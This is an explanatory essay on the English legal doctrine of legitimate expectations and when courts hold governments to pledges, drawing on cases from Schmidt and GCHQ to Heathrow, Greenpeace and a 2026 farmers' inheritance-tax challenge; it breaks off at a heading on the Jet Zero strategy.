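# Legitimate expectations and whether government policy pledges bind

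## How a government pledge can come before a court

Legitimate expectation is a doctrine of administrative law, the body of law that governs how public authorities use their powers. It allows a court, in some circumstances, to hold a public authority to a promise, a settled practice or a published policy, even though none of these is legislation. English judges developed it from the late 1960s, and courts in other common-law countries have adopted it to differing degrees. The doctrine addresses who can sue, and for what, when a government drops a public promise. Here, "pledge" means any public statement that a government will or will not do something, whether in an Act of Parliament or a newspaper interview.

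In 2025 two Cambridgeshire farmers, George Martin and his father Thomas, went to court over a government pledge to consult. At the time, owners of qualifying farmland or business property could leave it to heirs free of inheritance tax, without any cap. On 30 October 2024 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the UK's finance minister, had announced that from April 2026 full relief would cover only the first £1 million, with 50% relief above that. (Parliament eventually set the cap at £2.5 million.) The Martins argued that the government had promised, in policy papers of 2010, 2011 and 2017, to consult the public on significant tax reforms. It consulted only on how the cap would apply to property held in trusts, not on whether there should be a cap. The Martins, joined by an association of farmers and business owners, asked for a declaration, a formal statement by a court of how the law applies,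 that the government had unlawfully kept the consultation too narrow. They did not challenge the tax itself or ask for money.

The claimants in *George Martin & Ors (R, on the Application of) v The Chancellor* (2026) lost in the High Court on three grounds. Lady Justice Whipple held that the papers contained no clear promise to consult on the policy, that the claimants had sued too late, and that the dispute was not one for a court to decide. Only the first ground concerns the promise itself. Whether a citizen can enforce a pledge also depends in large part on the legal form the government chose and on the procedure for complaining.

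### The legal form of a pledge

Pledges differ most obviously in who can undo them.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can undo it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature, by passing another statute |
| Regulation | A minister or agency, under powers that a statute grants | The same minister or agency, by a new regulation; the legislature, by statute |
| Executive order | The US president, as a written direction to the executive branch | The same president or a later one, by a new order |
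| Published policy | A government department or other public body | The same body, by replacing or withdrawing it |
| Ministerial statement | A minister, in Parliament or outside it | The minister or a successor, by another statement |
| Manifesto | A political party before an election | The party once in office, by not acting on it |
| Treaty | States, usually through their executives | A state, by withdrawing on the treaty's terms; all the parties, by agreeing to change it |
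| Non-binding declaration | States, without intending legal obligations | Any participant, by ceasing to follow it |

A claimant who can rely on a statute can sue under it. Legitimate expectation matters for weaker forms of pledge, which a government can usually abandon with little formality. On 12 June 2025, about two weeks after the Martins filed their claim, the government published new tax policy principles to update its old approach. The High Court noted that on the same day the government disbanded the panel of tax professionals that had monitored its record on consultation.

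A government can also make the same pledge in several forms. In April 2004 Tony Blair, then Prime Minister, told the House of Commons that the British people would have a referendum on the European Union's proposed constitution. Ministers repeated the promise in a White Paper (a government policy document), wrote it into a Bill, and put it in the Labour Party's 2005 manifesto. Blair also made it to the *Sun* newspaper. After French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution, EU governments negotiated the Lisbon Treaty instead, and the British government decided that this treaty needed no referendum. A citizen, Wheeler, sued, arguing that the new treaty was essentially the same as the constitution.

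In *Wheeler, R (on the application of) v Office of the Prime Minister* (2008), Wheeler tried to hold the government to Blair's promise of a referendum in the High Court, but only Parliament can authorise one. His lawyers first sought a declaration that refusing a referendum was unlawful, then retreated to arguing that ministers had to introduce a Bill providing for one. The judges thought this odd, since ministers would have a duty to introduce a Bill that they were free to vote down. They also thought it impermissible, because a minister introduces a Bill as a Member of Parliament, and a court that ordered the minister to do so would be interfering in Parliament's proceedings. A declaration would have the same practical effect as an order. A pledge to legislate is therefore close to unenforceable in an English court, whatever words the minister used.

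Whether the minister spoke inside or outside Parliament matters less. Counsel for the Speaker of the House of Commons argued that nobody could base a claim on words spoken in Parliament, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 forbids courts to question proceedings there. The judges did not need to decide the point, but they doubted the argument because a claimant who relies on a minister's words is not questioning them.

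Legislation also overrides any weaker form of pledge. In *Wheeler*, the High Court referred to an earlier case, *Begbie*, in which Labour had promised in opposition to keep funding children who already held places under a state-funded school scheme. After the election, Parliament passed an Act that funded them only to the end of primary education, except in individual cases, and the appeal judges refused to hold the minister to a promise that conflicted with the Act.

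### Treaties and domestic law

A promise that binds a state under international law may have no force in its domestic law. The UK has a dualist system, which treats the two as separate bodies of rules. When the UK ratifies a treaty, it accepts obligations to other states, but its courts keep applying existing domestic law until Parliament passes an Act to change it. In a monist system, a ratified treaty can become part of domestic law without a further statute.

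The High Court explained in *Wheeler* that ratification is an executive act under the Crown's prerogative, the powers that ministers exercise without needing a statute. If ratification alone changed domestic law, ministers could rewrite that law by agreement with foreign governments, without Parliament. For example, EU governments signed the Lisbon Treaty in December 2007, and a UK Act of June 2008 provided for its effect in domestic law. The Act also approved ratification, but only because a 2002 statute required Parliament's approval for any treaty that increased the European Parliament's powers.

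A treaty without an Act of this kind is an unincorporated treaty, and a UK court will not normally enforce it directly. A non-binding declaration is weaker still, because the states that agree its text do not intend to create legal obligations even among themselves. Parliament therefore has nothing to incorporate.

### Judicial review, standing and remedies

The usual way to challenge a broken pledge in England and Wales is judicial review, in which a court tests whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its policy was wise. *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) describes judicial review as a remedy of last resort, so a claimant with an adequate appeal or complaints procedure should generally use that first. The claimant also needs the court's permission to proceed, which the Martins never got.

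A claimant must file promptly, and in any event within three months of when the grounds for the claim first arose. The Martins filed on 27 May 2025, almost seven months after the Budget. They argued that they could not have known how narrow the consultation would be until the government published it in February. The High Court in *Martin* disagreed, because the policy paper of October 2024 already described a "technical consultation" about trusts, and industry groups had been writing to the government since November to complain about that narrow scope. The time limit therefore runs from when the government makes its change of course clear, and a claimant who waits to see whether ministers will relent may lose the chance to sue.

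A claimant must also have standing, which in judicial review means a sufficient interest in the matter. People whose legal rights or obligations are directly affected by the decision generally have it. An association or campaign group may also have it if it sues in the public interest and can show expertise and genuine involvement in the subject. The association in the Martins' case was formed on 12 May 2025, the day the claimants sent their first formal letter to the government, and the government objected to its standing. The claim failed for reasons that applied to all three claimants. The standing test is hard to apply to pledges made to the whole electorate, because they affect everyone rather than particular people. The High Court in *Wheeler* considered the related question of whether a promise to the public at large can create a legitimate expectation, and thought the size of the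 audience relevant but not decisive.

Successful claimants often get only a modest remedy. A quashing order sets the unlawful decision aside, and the court then generally sends the matter back to the same public body to decide again. The court can substitute its own decision only if it has quashed the ruling of a court or tribunal for an error of law and only one answer was possible without the error. A mandatory order compels a public body to act, and a prohibiting order stops it from taking a planned action. A declaration does not compel anyone to act, so a minister who ignores one is not in contempt of court, although the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary notes an expectation that public bodies will comply.

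All these remedies are discretionary, so the court may refuse one that would serve no useful purpose. By statute it must refuse relief if the outcome for the claimant would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting it. This seems a real obstacle for claimants who complain that the government did not consult, because a government that had made up its mind can argue that consulting would have changed nothing.

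Damages are rare because English law gives no general right to money for unlawful conduct by a public body. The claimant must have a separate cause of action, or recognised legal ground for payment, and must also seek another remedy in the same claim. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's list of common grounds includes false imprisonment and breach of statutory duty, but not a broken promise. Thomas Martin, who was 74, had done no estate planning because he counted on the old relief, and he feared his family would have to sell land to pay the tax. Even if he had won completely, he would have received a declaration and perhaps a fresh consultation, but no money towards the tax.

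### What a legitimate expectation is

A legitimate expectation is an expectation, created by a public body's promise, practice or policy, that a court will protect. ICLR's *Legitimate expectation*, a glossary entry from a publisher of English law reports, emphasises the assurance behind the expectation, which must be clear, unambiguous and unqualified. Disappointment is not enough, however bitter. The word "legitimate" can mislead, because a person may reasonably expect a minister to keep a promise and still have no expectation that the law will protect. The term is also somewhat circular, since it describes the result of the court's inquiry and does little to help the court reach one.

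The expectation may be procedural (a fair step before a decision, such as a hearing or consultation) or substantive (a particular outcome or benefit). If the Chancellor had promised the Martins that their relief would stay at 100%, they could have tried to argue for a substantive expectation. They pointed to no such promise, and claimed only that the government should have heard them first. A procedural expectation constrains a government less, because the government can consult and then do what it had planned.

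The phrase "legitimate expectation" entered English law almost in passing. In 1968 the Home Office admitted foreigners for full-time study at recognised educational establishments, including the Hubbard College of Scientology in East Grinstead, where about 100 of the 234 students came from abroad. That July the Minister of Health told the House of Commons that the government considered Scientology socially harmful and that foreign students at its colleges would get no extensions of stay. The change took effect immediately on the strength of his statement. Two Americans sued on behalf of themselves and 50 others, arguing among other things that the Home Secretary should have given them a hearing before refusing to extend their permits. In the Court of Appeal's decision in *Schmidt & Anor v Secretary of State for Home Affairs* (1968, reported 1969), Lord Denning said that the duty to hear a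 person depends on whether they have "some right or interest, or, I would add, some legitimate expectation" that it would be unfair to take away without hearing them.

Denning thought that a student whose permit was revoked early would have had a legitimate expectation of staying for the permitted time, and so should have had a chance to object. The students in *Schmidt* had no such expectation because their permitted time had run out. Lord Justice Widgery compared them to a tenant who takes a house for three months and would like to stay on. The expectation Denning described came from the permit itself and would have entitled its holder only to a hearing, so *Schmidt* offers little guidance on promises. Promises became prominent later. In a 1983 Hong Kong case, which counsel cited to the High Court in *Wheeler*, the Privy Council in London quashed an order removing an illegal entrant because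 the government had announced that people in his position could put their case before being removed, and had then not let him do so.

Judges have never been entirely comfortable with the doctrine, because it brings two principles into conflict. One is that people should be able to trust officials. Lord Justice Laws, in a 2005 judgment that the High Court quoted in *Wheeler*, said good administration requires public bodies to deal "straightforwardly and consistently with the public". The other is that a public body must not fetter its discretion, which means committing itself so firmly that it can no longer use a power as the public interest requires. The Court of Appeal applied that rule to the Scientology policy, holding that the Home Secretary could adopt a general policy so long as he remained ready to hear reasons for an exception. A binding promise looks rather like a fetter. Jonathan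 Moffett (2008), in *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations*, observes that the doctrine is sometimes at odds with this principle, and also with the principle that courts should not exercise discretions that belong to the authority.

When the government is elected, the objection is also a democratic one. The High Court in *Martin* pointed out that a government may need to raise money too quickly to consult, or may have come to power on a manifesto that already settled the policy. The High Court in *Wheeler* imagined a new government that promised another general election after three years and then changed its mind. The judges found it unthinkable that a court would enforce such a promise, and said Parliament and the voters would have to deal with it. That answer is persuasive for referendums and tax policy, but much less so for the man in Hong Kong, who could not realistically rely on an election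 to prevent his removal. The courts have kept the doctrine but limited it. They ask first whether the public body made a clear promise, and then whether going back on it would be unfair.

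## Which statements count as a promise

English judges test a promise by asking whether it was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification", a phrase from the tax case *MFK Underwriting* (1990). Investors had asked the Inland Revenue, then the UK's tax authority, how it would tax the inflation-linked part of the return on certain bonds. They sued when it decided to tax that part as income, which they said contradicted its earlier answers. Lord Justice Bingham held that an answer could bind the Revenue only if it met this test. The taxpayer also had to have described the transaction fully and made plain that they wanted a considered ruling. The investors had not done so, and they lost. According to the case note *Legitimate Expectation once created not withdrawn*, the Revenue may go back even on a statement that passes the test, unless that would be substantially unfair, and a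 court will not hold it to a statement that would prevent it from carrying out its statutory duties.

### Clear, unambiguous and unqualified

A general assurance is not clear enough to count as a promise, even if it is sincere. In the Court of Appeal case *Heathrow Hub Limited v The Secretary of State for Transport* (2020), the company Heathrow Hub wanted to extend one of Heathrow Airport's two runways so that it could operate as two. The airport's owner, Heathrow Airport Ltd, was promoting a separate third runway. In August 2016 the Transport Secretary, Chris Grayling, asked Heathrow Hub to obtain the owner's written assurance that it would build the extension if the government chose that scheme. The owner did not give one, and in October the government announced that it preferred the third runway.

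Heathrow Hub claimed a legitimate expectation that ministers would ignore its dependence on the airport's owner. Officials had told the company that they would treat all promoters fairly and equally, but the judges held that this was not a promise to disregard a particular risk. The declarations on AI that governments agreed at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 are similarly hard to treat as promises, because they consist largely of shared aims.

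A qualification can defeat an otherwise plain promise. In June 2016, Heathrow Hub and the government signed a Statement of Principles that excluded "any legitimate expectation, whether substantive or procedural". The judges could not see how the talks leading to it could have created such an expectation. That seems fair when a minister and a company negotiated the wording together, but harder to accept when the disclaimer is in the preface to public guidance.

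Rebecca Williams (2016), in *The Multiple Doctrines of Legitimate Expectations*, contrasts two cases about guidance. In *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), taxpayers relied on a Revenue booklet about when people who leave the UK stop being tax resident there. The Revenue won in the UK Supreme Court, mainly because it had warned in the preface that the notes were not legally binding and that how they applied depended on the facts of each case. Lord Mance dissented, pointing out that the Revenue published such guidance so that taxpayers would not need to look further. In *Khan* (1984), a man who hoped to adopt his brother's child from Pakistan had a Home Office letter setting out the criteria for entry. The Home Secretary then refused entry on a criterion the letter did not mention, and the Court of Appeal quashed the refusal.

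Williams finds no relevant difference between the cases except the warning, and expects authorities to respond by adding warnings to their guidance. That would make the guidance much less useful, since people who cannot rely on a booklet will contact the tax office instead. Courts could limit this effect by asking whether a warning actually qualifies the passage the claimant relied on, an approach that the word "relevant" in Bingham's test seems to support. A minister can also describe a present policy without promising to keep it. This distinction counted against solar developers in *Solar Century* when the government closed a subsidy scheme early.

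Judges can disagree about whether the same words are ambiguous. By 1973 the UK had removed the inhabitants of the Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, to make way for an American military base. In November 2000 the High Court held that the law keeping them out was invalid. The Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, announced that the government would not appeal and would introduce a new immigration law allowing the islanders back to the outer islands. He also mentioned an ongoing study of whether resettlement was feasible. The study's conclusions were discouraging, and in 2004 the government barred the islanders again.

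In *Bancoult (No 2)* (2008), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled for the government by three to two. Lord Hoffmann, in the majority, thought Cook had not clearly promised that the islanders could live there whatever the study found. Lord Bingham and Lord Mance thought his promise was clear. The judges disagreed because they read different amounts of background into a short announcement, and the *MFK* test gives little guidance on how much to consider. A misunderstanding of the test can hardly explain the disagreement, since Bingham had written it 18 years earlier.

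### Who speaks, and to whom

The words must come from the public body that the claimant wants to bind, or from someone with authority to speak for it. Heathrow Hub first put its scheme to the Airports Commission, an independent body that the government set up in 2012 to advise on runways. The Commission assessed the merits of the schemes but did not ask whether each promoter could deliver its own. In the Court of Appeal, the company's barrister accepted that he could not attribute the Commission's statements to the minister. He argued instead from the minister's having written the Commission's terms of reference, but the judges did not accept that this amounted to a promise about how the minister would later decide.

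An official who exceeds their authority does not bind their employer either. In private law, a business may have to honour the word of an agent who merely appears to have its permission. Local Government Lawyer's *Promises, promises* explains that this rule, called ostensible authority, does not help a claimant against a council. A council also cannot bind itself to do something that no statute empowers it to do, since otherwise it could enlarge its own powers by making promises. The principle is sound, but the citizen bears the loss and usually cannot check what an official may promise.

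The size of the audience matters more when the claimant wants a particular outcome than when they want a hearing. Williams describes a dispute in which many people went to court in Hong Kong to claim a right to live there. The government made announcements in the media and sent postcards to people who had already applied for judicial review. It asked them to take no further action and promised to follow the result of a test case. After losing that case, the government asked the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress to interpret the law, and the interpretation essentially contradicted the court's ruling. In *Ng Siu Tung* (2002), Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal protected people who had received postcards, but not those who had simply believed the announcements. In the 1983 Hong Kong case, however, a public announcement had been enough to secure a hearing.

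Courts have practical reasons to treat a promise to a few named people differently from one to everybody. The first has a predictable cost, while the second may commit a government to an entire policy. But a government also needs the public to believe its announcements. Williams points out that the Hong Kong authorities can presumably still manage a rush of claims by sending postcards, but that public announcements may no longer work.

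### Expectations from practice

A claimant can sometimes succeed even when the government made no statement. In the *GCHQ* case (1985), the government banned trade unions at its signals intelligence agency without consulting them. It had never promised to consult them, but it had done so for years whenever it changed important terms of employment. The House of Lords held that this practice would have obliged it to consult again if national security had not taken priority. Lord Fraser said a legitimate expectation could arise from a regular practice that the claimant could reasonably expect to continue.

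On its own, this is a generous test, since people can reasonably expect many official habits to continue. But the judges in *Heathrow Hub* said that a practice counts only if it amounts to an implied promise that is clear, unambiguous and unqualified. The Supreme Court had been similarly strict in *Gaines-Cooper*, where Lord Wilson required proof of a practice "so widespread, so well-established and so well-recognised" that it carried a commitment to the taxpayers concerned. *Unilever* (1996) met this standard. The Revenue had accepted late claims for tax relief for more than 20 years before it refused one, and the company won.

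Heathrow Hub had no comparable history. It relied on a "common understanding" that it said had emerged in its discussions with officials, who had come to realise that the airport's owner was unlikely to help a competitor before the government had chosen a scheme. The Court of Appeal held that this realisation was not a promise. It also endorsed the High Court's reasoning that the company had tried to comply with Grayling's request when he made it, without suggesting that the request was unlawful. A claimant who believes that an understanding exists would do well to object as soon as a minister departs from it.

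### Election and referendum pledges

Election pledges usually fail to count as promises because an opposition politician does not speak for a public authority. Landmark Chambers' *Promises promises* recounts that Heather Begbie was nine in February 1997 when the Leys School in Cambridge, an independent school that taught pupils to the age of 18, offered her a state-funded place. Labour planned to abolish the scheme that paid for such places. In November 1996 Tony Blair, then Leader of the Opposition, had told a parent in a letter that children already on the scheme would "continue to receive support until the end of their education". The text is in Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. Blair's pledge was clear, but he made it in opposition. Lord Justice Peter Gibson added in *Begbie* that a party cannot know all the implications of an issue until it takes office.

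Statements after the election did not help Begbie much more. The Education Secretary, David Blunkett, gave the impression that pupils in the junior departments of secondary schools would keep their funding until they were 18. According to The Independent's *Schools policy was botched but lawful*, the judges called his handling incompetent but held that the misstatement did not bind the government, which had corrected it within weeks. When a peer asked in the House of Lords whether Blair had at least a moral obligation to honour his words, the minister, Baroness Blackstone, said he did not.

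Blair had spoken as Prime Minister, so his authority was not the problem in *Wheeler*. But he had promised a referendum on the EU constitution, and Wheeler had to establish an implied promise of one on the Lisbon Treaty too. According to Monckton Chambers' *Rejection of Lisbon Treaty Referendum Claim* (2008), Wheeler did not establish one.

The judges in *Wheeler* agreed with the government's barrister, Jonathan Sumption, that a court had no standards for deciding how alike the two treaties were, and noted how widely opinion differed in the UK and abroad. Judges compare legal documents all the time, and those in *Wheeler* could have listed the differences between the treaties. But whether those differences were large enough to release a Prime Minister from a promise to voters is a political question, and the judges were right to treat it as one. JURIST's *UK High Court dismisses EU reform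 treaty lawsuit* (2008) reports that they also relied on Parliament's decision against a referendum, which it had considered when it passed the 2008 Act on the treaty.

*Wheeler* shows how easily a pledge about a future event can lapse. Politicians usually make such pledges before they know what form the event will take, and a small change may leave a court unable to say whether the promise still applies.

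### The Heathrow climate case

Judges have also used the test outside legitimate expectation cases, to decide what counts as government policy. Two environmental charities, Friends of the Earth and Plan B Earth, also challenged the third runway that Heathrow Hub opposed. In June 2018 the Transport Secretary designated the Airports National Policy Statement, the framework for judging any later application to build the runway. Section 5(8) of the Planning Act 2008 required the statement to explain how it took account of "Government policy" on climate change. The charities argued that this policy included the government's commitment to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that aims to hold global warming well below 2°C and pursue a limit of 1.5°C.

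They relied on two statements in the House of Commons. On 14 March 2016 Andrea Leadsom, an energy minister, said the government believed it would have to put the Paris goal of net zero emissions into UK law, and that "the question is not whether, but how we do it". She added that there were important questions to answer first. Net zero means that removals of greenhouse gases balance remaining emissions. Ten days later Amber Rudd, the Secretary of State for Energy and Climate Change, said much the same in the House. The UK signed the Paris Agreement that April and ratified it in November.

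The High Court rejected the claim in 2019. It held that the relevant policy was the national carbon target in the Climate Change Act 2008, which ministers could not change without following the Act's procedure. On 27 February 2020 the Court of Appeal disagreed. The three judges, who also rejected Heathrow Hub's appeal that day, held that "Government policy" was an ordinary English phrase, and that the two ministers' statements and the ratification of the Paris Agreement showed that the commitment to the agreement was part of that policy. On this view, section 5(8) only required the government to take account of its own policy. The judges ruled that the airports statement had no legal effect until the minister reviewed it.

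The government did not appeal the ruling, but Heathrow Airport Ltd did, and won. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (FoE Ltd) v Transport Secretary* (2020), Lord Hodge and Lord Sales wrote for a unanimous court that section 5(8) was meant to keep a national policy statement consistent with established policies. They took "Government policy" to mean carefully formulated written statements that the relevant departments had cleared across government. If any ministerial remark could qualify, they reasoned, civil servants would have to search Hansard and press statements for anything resembling a policy, and Parliament could not have intended such a "bear trap" for ministers.

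The judges accepted that something less formal might count in exceptional cases, but wanted firm limits so that officials could identify it. They took those limits from the law of legitimate expectations, which already had criteria for when a policy was definite enough to have legal consequences. The *MFK* test was therefore the "absolute minimum", and a statement could pass it and still not be government policy. Leadsom's and Rudd's statements failed the test because neither minister had mentioned the temperature targets and both had left open how the net zero goal would enter UK law. Ratification would also have failed, because the legislation needed to give effect to the treaty was still uncertain. By then, however, the charities no longer argued that ratification alone made the treaty government policy.

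The bear-trap argument is persuasive for stray remarks, because a missed statement could invalidate an entire national policy. The policy in this case had drawn more than 83,000 consultation responses, as the Court of Appeal recorded in *Heathrow Hub*. But the statements in this case were easy to find. Two ministers from the responsible department had made them in the Commons within ten days, about a treaty that the UK then ratified.

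The duty was also light, since section 5(8) required the Transport Secretary to explain how the airports policy took account of climate policy but did not require the two to match. Bingham had designed his test for the more serious question of when to hold a public body to its word. If a commitment must pass the same test before a planning document has to mention it, a minister can take political credit in Parliament for a commitment that fails the test while a colleague leaves it out of the document.

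The judges' better reason for their conclusion was that there was no settled policy to take into account in June 2018. In 2016 the Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, had recommended against setting new UK targets for the time being. The government did not put net zero by 2050 into law until June 2019. A Transport Secretary who wanted to apply Leadsom's commitment would have had no date or figure to work with.

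The outcome mattered less than the years of litigation might suggest, because anyone applying to build the runway would have to meet the carbon targets in force at the time of the decision. The UK Supreme Court also rejected the airport's argument that the target in the Climate Change Act was the only policy the government could have. Ministers could adopt a policy of asking Parliament for a specified new target, and section 5(8) would then apply to that policy. A pledge to legislate can therefore have some legal effect if a statute requires ministers to take account of their own policies, even though under *Wheeler* it is almost unenforceable as a promise.

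### One doctrine or several

Promises, practices and policies are rather different, and academic lawyers disagree about why all three should create legitimate expectations. Ahmed and Perry's *The Coherence of the Doctrine of Legitimate Expectations* (2014) argues that each involves a rule, and that having a legitimate expectation means that such a rule binds the public body. A policy is itself a rule about how officials will use a discretion. A promise brings a rule into operation, since people who make promises are generally required to keep them. A practice becomes a rule when officials treat it as a standard they ought to meet. This last point draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between rules and habits. For example, a department may answer letters within a week merely out of habit, but if its staff apologise when they take longer, they probably have a rule.

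This theory explains why judges look for a commitment behind a practice. It also explains *Rashid* (2005), in which an Iraqi Kurd won his case by relying on an asylum policy. The Home Office had not publicised the policy, so he had never heard of it and had no expectation in the everyday sense, but it was a rule and it applied to him. Ahmed and Perry treat whether a court should enforce the expectation as a separate question, whereas other lawyers say that a legitimate expectation exists only if the law will protect it.

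Williams thinks any theory that covers all the cases will be too general to help decide them, and would split the doctrine into three kinds of claim. The first resembles a contract, because the authority made a promise to get people to do something they would not otherwise have done, as with the Hong Kong postcards. The second concerns how authorities manage published policies, including how they treat people caught halfway by a change of policy. The third concerns equality, and arises when officials apply a policy to some people but not to others in the same position.

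The division affects who should win. On Williams's scheme, a claimant who demonstrably never knew of a promise should lose a contract-like claim, but ignorance would not matter in an equality claim like Rashid's. A large audience makes a statement look less like a bargain, but the case for equal treatment grows stronger as the authority treats more people the same way. Others would keep a single doctrine. Paul Daly's *A Pluralist Account of Deference and Legitimate Expectations* (2017) defends it as coherent even though no single justification explains all of it. Young, in *Stuck at a Crossroad?*, argues that English law needs both narrow rules and a broader principle.

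Ahmed and Perry better explain why a vague aspiration creates no expectation, which is that it contains no rule for officials to follow. But Williams's categories better explain why claims based on political pledges so often fail. Leadsom was not asking anyone to give something up in return for a net zero law, and no official was applying her statement to individual cases. The same is true of most of what ministers tell Parliament about their plans.

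## Promises to consult before policy changes

Courts enforce a promise to consult more readily than a promise of a particular outcome. The government can still decide as it likes after consulting, so a judge can find that the government should have consulted without deciding whether the new policy is a good one.

A public authority may break a promise of either kind if it has a strong enough reason in the public interest. *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* points out that good reasons for changing a policy are usually easier to find than good reasons for refusing to hear the people it affects. A shortage of money may justify ending a grant, for example, but it rarely explains why the minister could not have listened to the recipients first. Few Acts of Parliament prevent a minister from hearing people before deciding, whereas Labour's funding promise in *Begbie* conflicted with an Act.

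### The union ban at GCHQ

The staff of GCHQ had no legal right to consultation. Under their terms of employment, the Crown could change their conditions at any time. But managers had always consulted the unions since the agency took its present form in 1947. On 22 December 1983 Margaret Thatcher, who was Minister for the Civil Service as well as Prime Minister, gave an oral instruction that staff could no longer belong to national unions. On 9 January 1984 the Cabinet Secretary, Sir Robert Armstrong, wrote to assure the unions that the government would consult before permanently introducing lie-detector tests. The unions learned of Thatcher's instruction on 25 January, when the Foreign Secretary told the House of Commons.

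In the House of Lords' *In re the Council of the Civil Service Unions and others* (1984), the practice of consulting unions would have created a legitimate expectation, but national security overrode it. The government argued that consulting would have risked provoking the disruption that Thatcher wanted to prevent. Unions had taken industrial action at GCHQ seven times between February 1979 and April 1981, and about a quarter of the staff had gone on strike for a day in March 1981.

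The judges left it to the government to decide whether national security outweighed fairness, but they required evidence that security was the real reason for the decision. The government can lose for lack of evidence, as it did in 1916, when the Privy Council refused to let it requisition a cargo of copper because the Crown had not adequately shown an urgent national need.

In *GCHQ*, however, the evidence was rather weak. The government had not told the first judge, who ruled for the unions, that consultation risked provoking disruption, and the unions' barrister called the argument an afterthought. Armstrong's written statement did not make the point directly either. It described the unions' past conduct and Thatcher's view that consultation would have revealed where the agency was vulnerable. The House of Lords found this sufficient, and the ban stood.

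National security is an unusually strong reason for not consulting, so *GCHQ* gives little guidance on weaker ones. *Resiling From Legitimate Expectations* describes two that judges accepted. In a case brought by the Law Society, the Lord Chancellor had no time to consult, and in *BAPIO* consultation might have defeated the purpose of the decision. A finance minister could readily use the reasoning in *BAPIO*, because people who learn of a tax change in advance can rearrange their affairs to avoid it.

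### Ending a policy without notice

The GCHQ staff relied on a practice of consultation. Other claimants have argued that a settled policy can create a right to notice before it ends, even if officials have never consulted anyone about it. The leading case is the Court of Appeal's *R (Niazi) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008), which lawyers usually call *Bhatt Murphy* after one of the claimants.

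Home Secretaries had made discretionary payments to victims of miscarriages of justice since 1905. Parliament created a statutory scheme in 1988, but the discretionary one continued and covered some people the Act left out, such as those who had won an appeal within the normal time limit. On 19 April 2006 the Home Secretary abolished the discretionary scheme with immediate effect, except for applications already received. Three people who had instructed solicitors but not yet applied lost their chance of a payment. The Home Secretary also announced that the official who assessed compensation would allow legal costs only at legal aid rates. The official had previously based them on private rates, which were three to five times higher. Six firms of solicitors challenged that cut.

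Lord Justice Laws began with what he called the paradigm case, in which an authority gives an unequivocal assurance that it will give notice or consult before changing a policy. These claimants had received no such assurance. He also recognised an exceptional situation, in which an authority's past conduct has had so "pressing and focussed" an impact on a person or group that they have substantial grounds to expect the policy to continue for their particular benefit. The authority must then give them notice or consult them before ending it.

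Neither the applicants nor the solicitors qualified. According to New Law Journal's *Criminal litigation* (2008), the mere existence of the scheme created no legitimate expectation that it would continue, so the Home Secretary could withdraw it without notice or consultation. This was harsh on the three applicants, who would have kept their claims if they had applied a day earlier. But a general right to notice would encourage a rush of applications whenever a minister announced the end of a scheme, and might make governments reluctant to set up voluntary schemes. The exception is of little use to anyone complaining about national policy, because such a policy can hardly have a "pressing and focussed" impact on the whole population.

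### Greenpeace and nuclear power

An express promise to consult can protect a much larger group. In a 2003 White Paper on energy, the government declined to support new nuclear power stations and promised "the fullest public consultation" before it changed that position. It also promised to publish a further White Paper first, as World Nuclear News' *Consultation ruled 'seriously flawed'* recounts. Ministers announced a review of energy policy in November 2005 and held a 12-week consultation in early 2006. Tony Blair said the review would consider whether to "facilitate" new nuclear stations. On 11 July 2006 the government announced that it would support them.

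The environmental campaign group Greenpeace asked the High Court to quash the decision. According to The Independent, the government argued that the review was only part of an ongoing process that would ensure full consultation. Mr Justice Sullivan ruled against the government on 15 February 2007.

Judges assess consultations by four requirements from *Gunning*, a 1985 case about school closures in the London borough of Brent. The authority must consult while its proposals are at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously consider the responses. Sullivan applied these requirements leniently. *Greenpeace Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v Secretary of State* quotes him as saying that hindsight would almost always suggest improvements, and that a minister consulting the entire adult population had very broad discretion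 over how to do it. The consultation would be unlawful only if something had gone "clearly and radically wrong".

Sullivan found that it had. The consultation document looked like an issues paper, a preliminary survey of the questions, and contained no proposals. Thornton and Edwards write in *Power hungry* that it also had no substantive information on the two critical issues, the economics of new stations and the disposal of their waste. The detailed economic material came out only after the consultation closed.

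On waste, the consultation document misled readers about the position of the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which was advising the government. Monckton Chambers' *Greenpeace Wins its High Court Bid* (2007) notes that the committee's draft report came out two weeks after the deadline for responses. Sullivan held that people should have had a chance to respond to it. The 12-week consultation period was the minimum under the government's own code of practice, and he thought its length added to the impression that the exercise was preliminary. The Sustainable Development Commission, another official adviser, had suggested allowing nine months for much more substantial public engagement.

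Greenpeace might have had an arguable case even without the promise, since a government that chooses to consult must do so properly. But the promise determined what the government had to consult on. Ministers had promised the fullest consultation on whether to change their position, and a survey of issues could not meet that description. Without the promise, they could have defended their document as such a survey and argued that they had no duty to consult further before deciding.

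Sullivan gave Greenpeace less than it had wanted, granting a declaration instead of a quashing order, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*. Alistair Darling, the Trade and Industry Secretary, accepted the ruling and said he would consult again, although he spoke of "a race against time" with climate change. World Nuclear News reported that his department stressed that the judgment concerned its process, not nuclear power, and said it would still publish an energy White Paper that spring. The government held a new consultation in 2007 and published a White Paper supporting new nuclear stations in January 2008.

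Greenpeace therefore delayed the policy by about 18 months but did not change it. The delay let people comment on the material about cost and waste that had appeared too late in 2006, but this was a small gain for an organisation that opposed nuclear power altogether. A claimant today might not get even that. Since 2015 there has been a rule against granting relief where proper consultation would very probably have made no difference, and a government as committed to nuclear power as Darling's department was in 2007 would surely invoke it.

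The UK is a party to the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on public participation in environmental decisions, and Sullivan also said more broadly that consultation in this field was "no longer a privilege to be granted or withheld at will by the executive". Thornton and Edwards thought this might create a duty to consult on environmental policy even where no statute, promise or past practice required it. A more recent High Court decision on aviation gives that idea little support.

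### The Jet Zero strategy

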